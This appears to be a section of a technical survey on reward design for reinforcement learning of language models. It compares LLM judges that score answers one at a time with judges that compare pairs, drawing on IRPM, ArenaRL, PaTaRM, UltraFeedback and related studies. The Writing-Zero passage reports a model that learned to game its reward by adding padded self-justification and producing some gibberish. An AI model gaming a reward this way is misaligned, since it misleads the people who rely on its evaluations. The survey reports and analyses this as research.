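GRPO needs a reward for each answer in a group. For $n$ answers, a judge that scores each one once needs $n$ calls, while a judge that compares every pair needs $n(n-1)/2$, and the judge writes out its reasoning in every call. For eight answers, scoring takes 8 calls and comparison takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For 16 answers, scoring takes 16 calls and comparison takes 120 in one order. Song and colleagues used 64 prompts in each training step, so with eight answers per prompt, one step would take 512 scores or 1,792 comparisons.

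Some kinds of training avoid this problem. DPO needs only one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt, so a single comparison is enough. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced the judge RRM and used it to label the better of two answers to each of 80,000 prompts. A 7B model trained with DPO on those labels rose from 18.3 to 55.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, compared with 51.9 when trained on GPT-4o's labels.

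For larger groups, developers can skip some comparisons by running a knockout tournament, in which the judge compares answers in random pairs and only the winners advance. Eight answers take seven comparisons. A knockout works well for finding a single winner. When RRM-32B picked the best of eight solutions to maths problems, it chose a correct one 90.0% of the time with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings, which use many more comparisons.

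A knockout tournament is less suitable as a reward because it gives little information about how the losers compare. Four of the eight answers lose in the first round and tie. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best answer has a one in seven chance of meeting the best one in that round and finishing among those four.

For reinforcement learning, RRM therefore used Elo ratings. It compared each of eight answers with four random opponents, for a total of 32 comparisons. Comparing every pair once would take only 28, but random selection repeats some pairs and omits others. Random opponents reduce the number of comparisons only in larger groups. With 16 answers, for example, four opponents each require 64 comparisons instead of 120.

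Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used BRPO, a method that needs fewer comparisons. It picks one answer from the group at random as the reference and compares the others with it, so eight answers take seven comparisons. An answer that beats the reference gets +1, and any other answer gets −1. The reference comes from the current group, so it improves along with the model.

BRPO's drawback is its coarse reward. If the reference is the fifth-best of eight answers, the best four all get +1, and training treats them as equally good. If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly every answer gets the same reward. BRPO therefore drops any prompt where more than 80% of the rewards are the same.

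Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, measured how much such shortcuts lose. They trained an 8B model to plan trips several times, each time with a different tournament format. Other language models then compared the resulting travel plans with those of strong proprietary models, which gave the win rates in the table.

| Tournament format | Comparisons for 8 answers | Average win rate |
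|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| One reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout first compares each answer with a reference answer, then uses the results to arrange the bracket so that the best answers meet late. It did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half as many judge calls. It still took 28 calls because the judge saw each pair in both orders, whereas scoring the same answers would have taken eight.

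A full tournament also causes delay, because it can't finish until the slowest answer is complete. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes a live tournament that starts matching answers as soon as they are ready. The answers then face different opponents, so a simple win rate would favour those that met weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by estimating each answer's strength from which opponents it beat.

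### How IRPM learns scores from pairs

Song and colleagues avoid tournaments by training a judge to score answers. They began with HelpSteer3, a set of more than 40,000 pairs of answers. People had marked the better answer in each pair and how much better it was, but the answers had no individual scores. The researchers removed very long items and pairs with only a slight preference, which left about 21,000 pairs.

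Training on one pair takes four steps:

1. The judge reads the prompt and the preferred answer. It writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10, following a rubric that covers accuracy, completeness, safety and other qualities. It does this several times, with some randomness, so the scores vary.
2. It does the same for the rejected answer, without seeing the preferred one.
3. Each score earns a reward that depends on how it compares with the scores for the other answer.
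4. GRPO updates the judge from these rewards, calculating the average separately for the preferred and the rejected answer.

Song and colleagues tried several rewards. Their first, IRPM-Preference, uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If $s_i^c$ is one of $G$ scores for the preferred (chosen) answer and $s_j^r$ is one of $G$ scores for the rejected answer, the rewards are

$$r_i^c = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \sigma(s_i^c - s_j^r), \qquad r_j^r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sigma(s_i^c - s_j^r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

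The reward for each score is the average probability that the preferred answer would win, given that score. High scores for the preferred answer and low scores for the rejected answer therefore earn high rewards.

The version they settled on, IRPM-Mean, compares each score with the other answer's average, $\bar{s}$:

$$r_i^c = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_i^c > \bar{s}^r + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_j^r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_j^r < \bar{s}^c - \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

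The margin $\delta$ is 0 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a strong one.

Suppose the margin is 0. The judge scores the preferred answer 7 and 8, which average 7.5, and the rejected answer 6 and 8, which average 7.

| Answer | Score | Bradley–Terry reward | Group-mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 7 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Preferred | 8 | 0.69 | +1 |
| Rejected | 6 | 0.81 | +1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 0.38 | −1 |

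The Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred answer's score of 7 a 73% chance of winning against the rejected answer's score of 6 and a 27% chance against its score of 8. The reward is the average of the two, 0.50. The 7 fails under the group-mean rule because it equals the rejected answer's average of 7 instead of exceeding it.

With these scores, both rewards lead to the same training, because GRPO's rescaling turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1. The judge learns to give the preferred answer an 8 more often and the rejected answer a 6 more often.

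Using the average makes the reward less noisy than J1's one-to-one matching of scores. The 8B IRPM judge averaged 71.6% on two benchmarks with two scores per answer, 74.0% with four, and 73.7% with eight.

Training also requires the judge's scores for the same answer to vary. If the judge gives the preferred answer a 5 every time and the rejected answer an 8 every time, every score earns −1 under the group-mean rule. GRPO then has no difference in reward to learn from, even though the judge ranks the answers wrongly. This fits the finding that training with less randomness in the judge's outputs lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.1%.

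### Why the first version collapsed

Training with the Bradley–Terry reward failed because the scores kept spreading apart until training became unstable. The other versions all improved on the untrained judge.

The reason is that the two rewards have different effects once the judge already ranks the answers correctly. Suppose it scores the preferred answer 8 and 9 and the rejected answer 3 and 4. Under the group-mean rule, all four scores earn +1, so GRPO changes nothing. The Bradley–Terry rewards for the 8 and the 9 are 0.988 and 0.995. The difference is tiny, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these rewards become −1 and +1. Training pushes the preferred answer's score towards 9 as strongly as if the 8 had been a mistake, and it pushes the rejected answer's score towards 3. Nothing stops this until the scores reach the ends of the scale.

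A judge whose scores are all near 0 or 10 is a poor source of rewards because it can no longer separate a good answer from a slightly better one. It may still pick the right answer in an easy pair.

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, found the same problem in a judge of generated and edited images. The judge writes a checklist for each image, answers yes or no to each item, and then gives a score. It learned first from scored examples and then from about 4,000 pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward pushed the scores of preferred and rejected images towards opposite ends of the scale. Bai and colleagues replaced it with a group-mean rule that gives a fixed reward once a score is far enough on the right side of the other image's average, so widening the gap further does not increase the reward. The finished judge scores one image at a time, and they report that using its scores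 as the reward consistently improved several image models.

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) also compared each score with the other answer's average, and they tested two reward schemes. One gave 1.3 for any lead over the other answer. The other gave 1.2 for a lead of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. Their 8B judge collapsed late in training with the constant reward but remained stable with the graded one. They think the constant reward let the judge earn the full reward for tiny leads, and that its leads then became too small to withstand noise.

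This can be reconciled with IRPM, in which giving larger leads a higher reward caused the collapse. The graded reward in PaTaRM stops rising once the lead exceeds two points, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward keeps rising however large the lead. A reward may need to encourage a clear lead without rewarding any further increase. IRPM's margin does something similar for strong preferences, and it raised the 8B judge's average from 72.9% to 74.0%. Still, IRPM worked without the margin, so a constant reward doesn't always fail.

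### Scoring and comparing judges trained on the same data

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of judge from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs. The table shows their accuracy in percent. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |

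The Bradley–Terry model also scores one answer at a time, but it outputs only a number. IRPM beat it by 5.5 points on average, which suggests that writing a critique first makes a judge's scores much better.

The near-tie in average scores between IRPM and the comparing judge is less convincing than it looks. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so IRPM's 3.5-point lead there is about 12 pairs and could be chance. The comparing judge leads by 4.7 points on RM-Bench, which is more than ten times larger. It was also slightly ahead when Song and colleagues trained 8B judges with the same number of samples per pair. With eight samples, it averaged 74.9% against 74.0% for IRPM, and it also led with four and sixteen.

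All these judges were trained on a single dataset, and the team that compared them had designed one of them. Song and colleagues disclose that some of their team work for companies affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but this matters less here because all three judges in the table use the same Qwen model. A more common risk is that a team spends more effort tuning its own method than the alternatives.

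IRPM's results against judges from other teams are good but uneven. Song and colleagues report that their 8B judge beat the scoring version of TIR-Judge by an average of 2.8 points on three benchmarks. TIR-Judge did better on PPE Correctness, which that average excludes, scoring 70.3% to their judge's 68.7%.

#### Ties and votes

The 32B judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two scores per answer reduced ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced them to 0.47%. Accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.2% with one score to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight, close to the 81.8% of J1's 32B pairwise judge.

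Ties had already received half credit, so resolving them all correctly would have added less than four points. The gain was 4.2 points, so averaging must also have corrected some wrong choices.

These extra votes offset the calls saved by scoring. With eight votes each, scoring eight answers takes 64 calls, more than the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders. With four votes each, it takes 32 calls, as many as RRM's Elo method.

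#### The critique

When Song and colleagues trained the 8B judge to give a score without a critique, its average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 71.6%. Most of the loss was on JudgeBench, where accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.4%. These drops may understate the critique's effect, because the judge without a critique may still have reasoned privately before scoring. Qwen3 has a mode that allows this, and Song and colleagues used it for their untrained baseline.

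In one example, an answer to a physics question uses the right relationship between wavelength and frequency but multiplies where it should divide. It also names option B at the start and option A at the end. The judge points out both faults in its critique and gives the answer a score of 2.

The critiques generally match the scores. GPT-5 read 2,000 critiques without the scores and guessed each score, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the real ones. In two other language model checks, on 1,000 critiques, 96% were rated factually correct but only 86% were rated relevant to the score. A reader can therefore usually tell from the critique why an answer got its score, though a critique that matches the score can still be wrong about the answer.

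#### A scoring judge that compares

PaTaRM provides a second comparison with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. Its judge scores each answer with a rubric that combines fixed criteria with new ones for each prompt. At 8B, the Bradley–Terry model scored 86.3% on RewardBench and PaTaRM scored 84.3%, but on RM-Bench PaTaRM scored 78.7% and the Bradley–Terry model 70.3%. The untrained base model scored 71.0% on RM-Bench, so Bradley–Terry training made it slightly worse on that benchmark.

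PaTaRM was also better at picking the best of eight answers when Qwen3-4B wrote them. Its picks won 20.0% of comparisons against a stronger model's answers, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley–Terry model's picks. When GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, both models' picks won about 59.9%.

Jian and colleagues then gave PaTaRM both answers at once and asked it to choose, although it had been trained only to score. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.3% to 87.0% for the 8B judge and from 87.2% to 89.7% for the 14B judge. So even a judge trained this way may do better when it can see the other answer.

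### Models trained on the judges' rewards

Benchmark accuracy is only an indirect measure of a reward, because the purpose of a reward is to train a better model. Song and colleagues used IRPM-32B as the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions from WebInstruct, without the reference answers. They tested the trained Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects.

Training with IRPM raised the model's accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, a better result than training with RRM or with Skywork, a reward model that outputs only a number. With four votes per answer, accuracy reached 56.6%, which also beat training with RM-R1, another judge that compares answers and reasons before its verdict. Song and colleagues claim a lead over RM-R1 only for the four-vote version.

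The larger Qwen2.5-14B rose from 53.3% to 65.0%. Training with the reference answers reached 66.6%, using four times as much data. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training with IRPM reached 44.9%, slightly better than the 43.4% from training with reference answers. A judge's scores can therefore largely replace an answer key, at least on exam questions.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the two formats. Song and colleagues changed only the reward model, but the reward models differed in much more than format. RRM was trained on 420,000 pairs, RM-R1 on 73,000 and IRPM on 21,000, and the pairwise judges used different base models from IRPM. The pairwise judge from the same-data test would have been a better baseline.

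The IRPM paper's timing measurements do use reward models trained on the same data from the same base model, but the paper reports only how long each one took.

| Reward model | Training the judge | Reinforcement learning | Judging, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |

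IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 because it needs several samples for both answers in every pair. Reinforcement learning then took 61 fewer hours with IRPM than with RM-R1. In total, IRPM took 129 hours and RM-R1 took 168, and the saving would grow if a developer used the same judge to train several models.

But the shorter time and the lead over RM-R1 come from different set-ups. The 210 seconds appear to be for one score per answer, while the lead over RM-R1 needed four scores per answer. Song and colleagues describe the four-vote version as having the same computing budget as the pairwise judges. A developer can use IRPM to save time or to get a better model, but these results don't show that it does both in the same set-up.

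The number of answers per prompt is also unclear. In the main text, Song and colleagues compare IRPM's 8 calls with RRM's 32, which assumes eight answers per prompt, but their training settings list four. Comparing every pair of four answers takes only six calls, so scoring would save few calls.

Jian and colleagues trained models on PaTaRM's scores too. They used prompts that ask for specific things and tested the models on IFEval and InfoBench, which check how well an answer follows instructions.

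| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, InfoBench | Qwen3-14B, IFEval | Qwen3-14B, InfoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Skywork's scores | 46.7 | 78.7 | 89.8 | 87.8 |
| PaTaRM's scores | 49.2 | 84.3 | 90.9 | 89.2 |

PaTaRM gave the best result in every column, with much larger gains for the weaker model. On two sets of maths problems, it also did slightly better than a program that checked the final answer, but that was early in training, and the program might have caught up later. These experiments support written critiques over numbers alone, but they don't include a judge that compares responses.

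### Evidence for pairwise rewards

The strongest case for pairwise rewards comes from writing tasks. Jia and colleagues trained a pairwise judge that sets out principles for good writing, critiques two texts and scores each one. They trained two writing models from the same base model, one using this judge for rewards and the other using a conventional reward model that outputs one number for each text.

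| Measure | Single-number reward model | Comparing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on creative writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy on everyday writing pairs | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Trained writer's score on the team's test set | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Average length of the writer's texts | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Length of added self-justification | 417 | 58 |

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the absolute-scoring judge, but training with it produced a better writing model. The model trained on absolute scores had learned to add long explanations of how well its text met the request, and some of its texts were gibberish. It still scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, against 8.29 for the other model, so the benchmark's judge apparently rewarded the same flaws as the reward model. The judges' accuracy was misleading here, which is a good reason to test a reward by training a model with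 it.

Human readers saw a smaller difference. Jia and colleagues also trained two writing models, both starting from a model that had already learned from example texts, and showed people 166 pairs of their outputs. People preferred the output of the model trained with comparisons in 28 pairs and the other model's output in 18, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They called the remaining 120 pairs equal.

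The conventional reward model in this experiment wrote no critique, so the result doesn't show that comparison beats a scoring judge that writes one, like IRPM. The two writers also learned through different algorithms, BRPO and GRPO. Both reward an answer relative to others in its group, so the relative reward alone probably doesn't explain why only one writer learned to pad its texts. Writing a critique may have helped the comparison judge avoid rewarding padding.

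#### When all the answers are good

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues argue more generally against scores. As a model improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and a judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. In one group they examined, the random variation between repeated scores was about as large as the differences between answers. GRPO makes this worse because it rescales the scores within each group, so small differences that may be noise can affect training as much as large ones. For example, scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

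Zhang and colleagues avoid scores by turning the tournament ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0. But this also amplifies noise. In a group of eight, GRPO always gives the top answer an advantage of about +1.5, even if all eight are equally good and the top one won by luck. Ranking helps only if the judge's comparisons are more reliable than its scores. That seems likely when the answers differ slightly but genuinely in quality, and less likely when they are equally good, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* found.

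Their results are striking all the same. The win rates are again against the outputs of strong proprietary models.

| Training | Travel planning | Research reports | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 80.3 |

On travel planning, reinforcement learning with scores achieved nothing on average. On research reports, the model trained on scores produced a valid report in only 17% of attempts, compared with 99% for ArenaRL. Most failures happened because the model ran out of space before it finished.

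However, the scoring judge saw only the final answer, while the comparing judge also saw the model's reasoning and its use of tools such as search, with a rubric for assessing them. The comparing judge could therefore favour an efficient search over a wasteful one, which may explain much of the difference in valid reports. A scoring judge could read the same record, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that. The extra information doesn't as easily explain ArenaRL's lead of almost seven points on writing benchmarks that use scores, because the writing tasks need no tools.

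#### A controlled test without written feedback

In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the format more cleanly, though in a very different field. They trained a model to generate videos of unusual driving scenes, such as a car spinning or rolling over. To reward it for realistic-looking vehicles, they built a scoring model and a comparing model on the same image recognition system, neither of which writes feedback.

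The comparing model picked the better of two vehicle images 95% of the time, and the scoring model 91%. When each model supplied the reward for the same five scenes, the comparing model led to vehicles with better shapes and textures, while the scoring model brought little improvement and sometimes introduced new flaws. The researchers judged this by watching the videos and reported no measurements.

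Their reward also has a protection against noise that ArenaRL's ranking lacks. A vehicle image gets credit for a win only if the model assigns a probability above 85% to that image being better, so two nearly equal images usually produce no winner.

For each vehicle in each frame, they compared all 120 pairs among 16 candidate videos. The computation that led Song and colleagues to use scores is much less of a problem here, because the system can analyse each image once and reuse the result in all 15 comparisons that include it. A judge that writes feedback has to read both answers and write a new critique for every pair.

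## Training a reward model on scores or on score differences

A judge that writes feedback is slow to run at every step of reinforcement learning, so many developers run it only once, to score a large set of answers. They then use the results to train a separate reward model that outputs only a number.

The scores can train the reward model directly, so that it learns to predict a 4 where the judge gave a 4. Or the developer can first turn the scores into pairs and train the reward model to put the higher-scored answer ahead. (IRPM goes the other way and learns scores from pairs.)

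### From GPT-4's ratings to pairs

The best-known dataset for the second approach is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It contains four answers to each of about 64,000 instructions, from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each rating. GPT-4 received all four answers in one prompt, so its ratings aren't absolute scores in the strict sense.

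Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four ratings and derived 340,025 pairs from the averages, much as Kim and colleagues later derived the Preference Collection for Prometheus 2. Four answers make six pairs, which would give about 384,000, and the missing 11% are presumably ties.

They then trained a reward model, UltraRM, with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r$ is the reward model's output, $y_c$ the higher-rated answer and $y_r$ the lower-rated one, the loss is

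$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\bigr)$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between the two average ratings, rescaled to at most 1. If the reward model puts the better answer ahead by 0.5, the loss is 0.58 with a margin of 0.25 and 0.97 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the two rewards further apart when GPT-4's ratings differ more. These pairs therefore keep some of the information in GPT-4's ratings.

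Other conversions discard that information. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the developers of the chatbot Zephyr took the top-rated answer as the winner and one of the other three at random as the loser. DPO then treats narrow and wide wins alike. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still uses UltraFeedback's original pairs as a baseline for newer ways of selecting pairs.

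Cui and colleagues also trained a version of UltraRM on overall scores that GPT-4 had given one answer at a time. It did about as well as UltraRM on three sets of human preferences but worse on WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions (62.0% accuracy against 65.2%). They suggest that rating separate aspects may be more precise, and that seeing all four answers may stop GPT-4 from applying a different standard to each. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

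### When the judge is harsher on one prompt

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when it helps to turn existing scores into pairs. It cites earlier work with mixed results. Turning numerical values into pairs helped in a study of mathematical reasoning, but neither method was consistently better for learning Atari games.

Their analysis compares two ways of fitting a function $f$ to the same scores. There are $n$ prompts with $k$ answers each, and $r_{ij}$ is the score of answer $j$ to prompt $i$. Value regression fits the scores themselves:

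$$L_{\text{scores}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl(f(x_i, y_{ij}) - r_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

Value difference regression fits the gaps between answers to the same prompt:

$$L_{\text{differences}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{j<l} \Bigl(\bigl[f(x_i, y_{ij}) - f(x_i, y_{il})\bigr] - \bigl[r_{ij} - r_{il}\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

Training a reward model on score differences, unlike using a Bradley–Terry loss, takes into account the exact size of each gap and keeps ties as gaps of zero instead of dropping them.

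Suppose a reward model has to learn how much each correct point adds to an answer's score. A consistent judge would give every answer a score of 3 plus its number of correct points. The actual judge follows this rule on the first prompt but gives scores that are 2 lower on the second.

| Prompt | Answer | Correct points | Consistent judge | Actual judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
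| 1 | B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | D | 3 | 6 | 4 |

B beats A by 1 and D beats C by 1 whichever judge we use, so a model fitted to the differences learns that each correct point adds 1 to the score. The straight line that best fits the raw scores is flat. It predicts a 4 for every answer, with an average squared error of 0.5, while a line with the right slope has an error of at least 1. A model fitted to the raw scores therefore learns that correct points add nothing, and it predicts the same score for A and B.

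The scores mislead here because the judge was harsh on the prompt with the better answers. If its harshness were unrelated to the quality of the answers, the errors would tend to cancel out over many prompts. A flexible reward model could also learn to recognise the kind of prompt on which the judge is harsh. The scores do harm when the judge's harshness shifts between prompts in ways that the reward model can't represent, and those shifts correlate with a feature that it can represent.

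The problem arises only when a developer trains a reward model across prompts. If the developer instead uses the judge's scores directly as the reward in GRPO, a shift shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out, because GRPO subtracts each group's average reward.

### What the analysis assumes and proves

The main assumption is that the judge's expected score splits into two parts:

$$r^*(x, y) = f^*(x, y) + b(x)$$

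The reward model must be able to learn $f^*$, which depends on the answer. The shift $b$ can have any value, but it must be the same for all answers to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues leave open whether this holds for language models.

Several known judge errors don't cancel when one score is subtracted from another. A preference for a confident tone, for example, raises one answer's score and not the other's. A short scale can also keep a judge's harshness from cancelling. The three explanations of the blue sky scored 4, 4 and 1. A judge that is two points harsher can give the correct explanations 2 each but can't go below 1 for the wrong one, so the gap shrinks from three points to one.

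Random variation between runs doesn't cancel either. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that answer. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 also gave average ratings between 7 and 8 to answers that GPT-4 had rejected. This inflation cancels if the better answers' ratings are inflated by the same amount, but the judges often gave tied ratings, which leave no difference to learn from.

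Lee and colleagues first study the case where training picks from a finite list of candidate functions. Leaving out constants and a factor that grows slowly with the length of the list, they prove these limits on the squared error in the differences between answers:

$$\text{scores: } \varepsilon + \frac{F^2 + FR}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nk} \qquad\qquad \text{differences: } \frac{F^2}{n} + \frac{FR + \sigma^2}{nk}$$

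Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains even with the best candidate, $F$ is the largest value any candidate outputs, $R$ is the largest possible score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Fitting differences removes $\varepsilon$, which more data can't reduce. It also divides the term $FR$ by the number of answers instead of the number of prompts, so with four answers per prompt that term is four times smaller.

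These are upper limits on error, so a smaller limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. But Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which fitting scores probably leads to some wrong choices, while the probability that fitting differences finds the best answer approaches one as prompts are added.

For linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, neither method is always better. Differencing still removes the shared error, but it can raise the variance of the estimate because it discards the information in the overall level of the scores. Suppose a consistent judge gives 4 to both answers to one prompt, each with one correct point, and 6 to both answers to another, each with three. The raw scores show that each correct point adds one to the score, which can't be inferred from the differences because they are all zero.

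In a less extreme case, an important feature appears in only a small fraction $p$ of answers. One term in the limit for differences then grows in proportion to $1/p$, while the corresponding term for scores can stay small. The term for differences shrinks with the square of the number of scored answers, so it matters most for small datasets.

Lee and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 200 prompts and eight scored answers per prompt. The possible answers fell into two groups, the better group depended on the prompt, and the sample came from one group 98% of the time. The table shows how much more true reward the model lost by fitting scores than by fitting differences, so a negative number means that fitting scores was better. The typical size of the learnable reward was 1.

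| Typical size of the shared error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss from fitting scores | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |

In this simulation, when the comparisons that mattered were rare, fitting scores had a real but tiny advantage, while its disadvantage grew large. When the sample never included the other group, no pair contained those comparisons, and fitting differences lost 0.839 more than fitting scores when there was no shared error.

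A developer doesn't have to know in advance which case applies. Lee and colleagues also trained on a weighted mix of the two losses and chose the weights by testing how well each mix predicted differences on held-out prompts. The chosen mix performed close to the better method whenever both groups appeared in the sample.

### Experiments on language-model answers

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B to generate 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets. They scored the answers with three existing reward models. They then fitted linear models to Llama's internal representations of the answers, using 800 prompts and between 2 and 512 scored answers per prompt. For each of the other 200 prompts, each fitted model picked one of the 1,000 answers.

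With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, all three reward models picked better answers when trained on score differences than when trained on the scores themselves. With 512, training on differences cut the average gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the number of scored answers per prompt.

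Few real datasets have close to 64 answers per prompt. UltraFeedback has four, so this experiment gives people who use that dataset little reason to expect a gain. The scores also came from reward models that write no feedback, and the same models decided which answer was best. The test therefore measures how well each method reproduces those models' scores, not whether people would prefer the chosen answers.

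A second experiment used reward models to guide a step-by-step search for solutions to competition maths problems. With a linear reward model, the search solved 16 of 100 problems when the model was trained on pairs and 15 when it was trained on scores. With a small neural network, it solved 13 with pairs and 10 with scores. Lee and colleagues ran the search only once with each model, so these gaps could easily be chance. The pairs recorded only which step was better, and Lee and colleagues trained on them with a Bradley–Terry loss, which the proofs don't cover.

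In all of this work, the scores are collected first and only their use varies. A result in favour of training on differences is therefore not evidence that a judge should compare answers directly, because a developer can have the judge score each answer alone and then subtract the scores. Testing whether direct comparison adds anything requires data with both scores and direct comparisons.

### Ratings and direct preferences for the same answers

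Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds from people and from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Each answer got a rating from 1 to 7, and each pair got a separate verdict, which could be "equal". The choice implied by the ratings failed to match the direct verdict on 58% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.4% for people. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.)

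Most of these mismatches involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The answer with the higher rating lost the pairwise comparison in 8.9% of pairs when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge and in 14.2% when people were.

People also disagree with each other when they use the same format. When a fourth annotator compared the same pairs as three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit if only one side called the pair equal. Under the same rule, agreement between the human ratings and the pairwise verdicts was 63.1%. The two formats therefore disagreed about as much as people using the same format did, so ordinary noise may explain much of the reported disagreement between formats.

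Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The picks of the model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time and those of the model trained on comparisons won 45.1%, while a random answer won 33.9%.

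Training on comparisons no longer had an advantage when people rated the answers instead of comparing them. It improved the win rate by 4.3 points, while training on ratings improved it by 5. The same thing happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. A developer who tests two reward models in only one format may therefore favour the one trained in that format. The different loss functions don't seem to be the cause, since Bansal and colleagues saw the same pattern after converting the ratings into pairs.

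*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison, using only human labels. Three to five annotators rated both answers to a prompt, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better. The two kinds of label agreed far more than in the earlier study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the strength of preference. That makes sense because the same people gave both labels with both answers in view, and the team averaged the most similar labels. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

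All the models in the next table started from Llama 3.1 70B. The last two are judges that read both answers and choose.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then pairs derived from the ratings | 92.9% |
| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |
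| Judge that writes a justification, then chooses | 88.1% |
| Judge that only chooses | 90.0% |

Reward models trained on ratings and on preferences did equally well, provided that preference training used the strength of each preference. Weighting multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by this strength, which runs from 1 to 3. A margin, as used in UltraRM, subtracts the strength from the difference between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, and can penalize a correct prediction. If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher and the annotators called it much better (a strength of 3), the loss is 2.13 with a margin and 0.94 with weighting. UltraRM's margins never exceed 1, which limits this problem.

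Pairs derived from the ratings added nothing to a model that had already learned from the ratings, while real preferences added 0.7 points. The team used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. The difference was larger when they used the pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of helpfulness, the model trained on real preferences scored 40.4 and the one trained on derived pairs scored 32.6, compared with 38.1 before DPO. On Arena-Hard, they scored 52.8 and 47.7 respectively, both below the 55.7 from before DPO.

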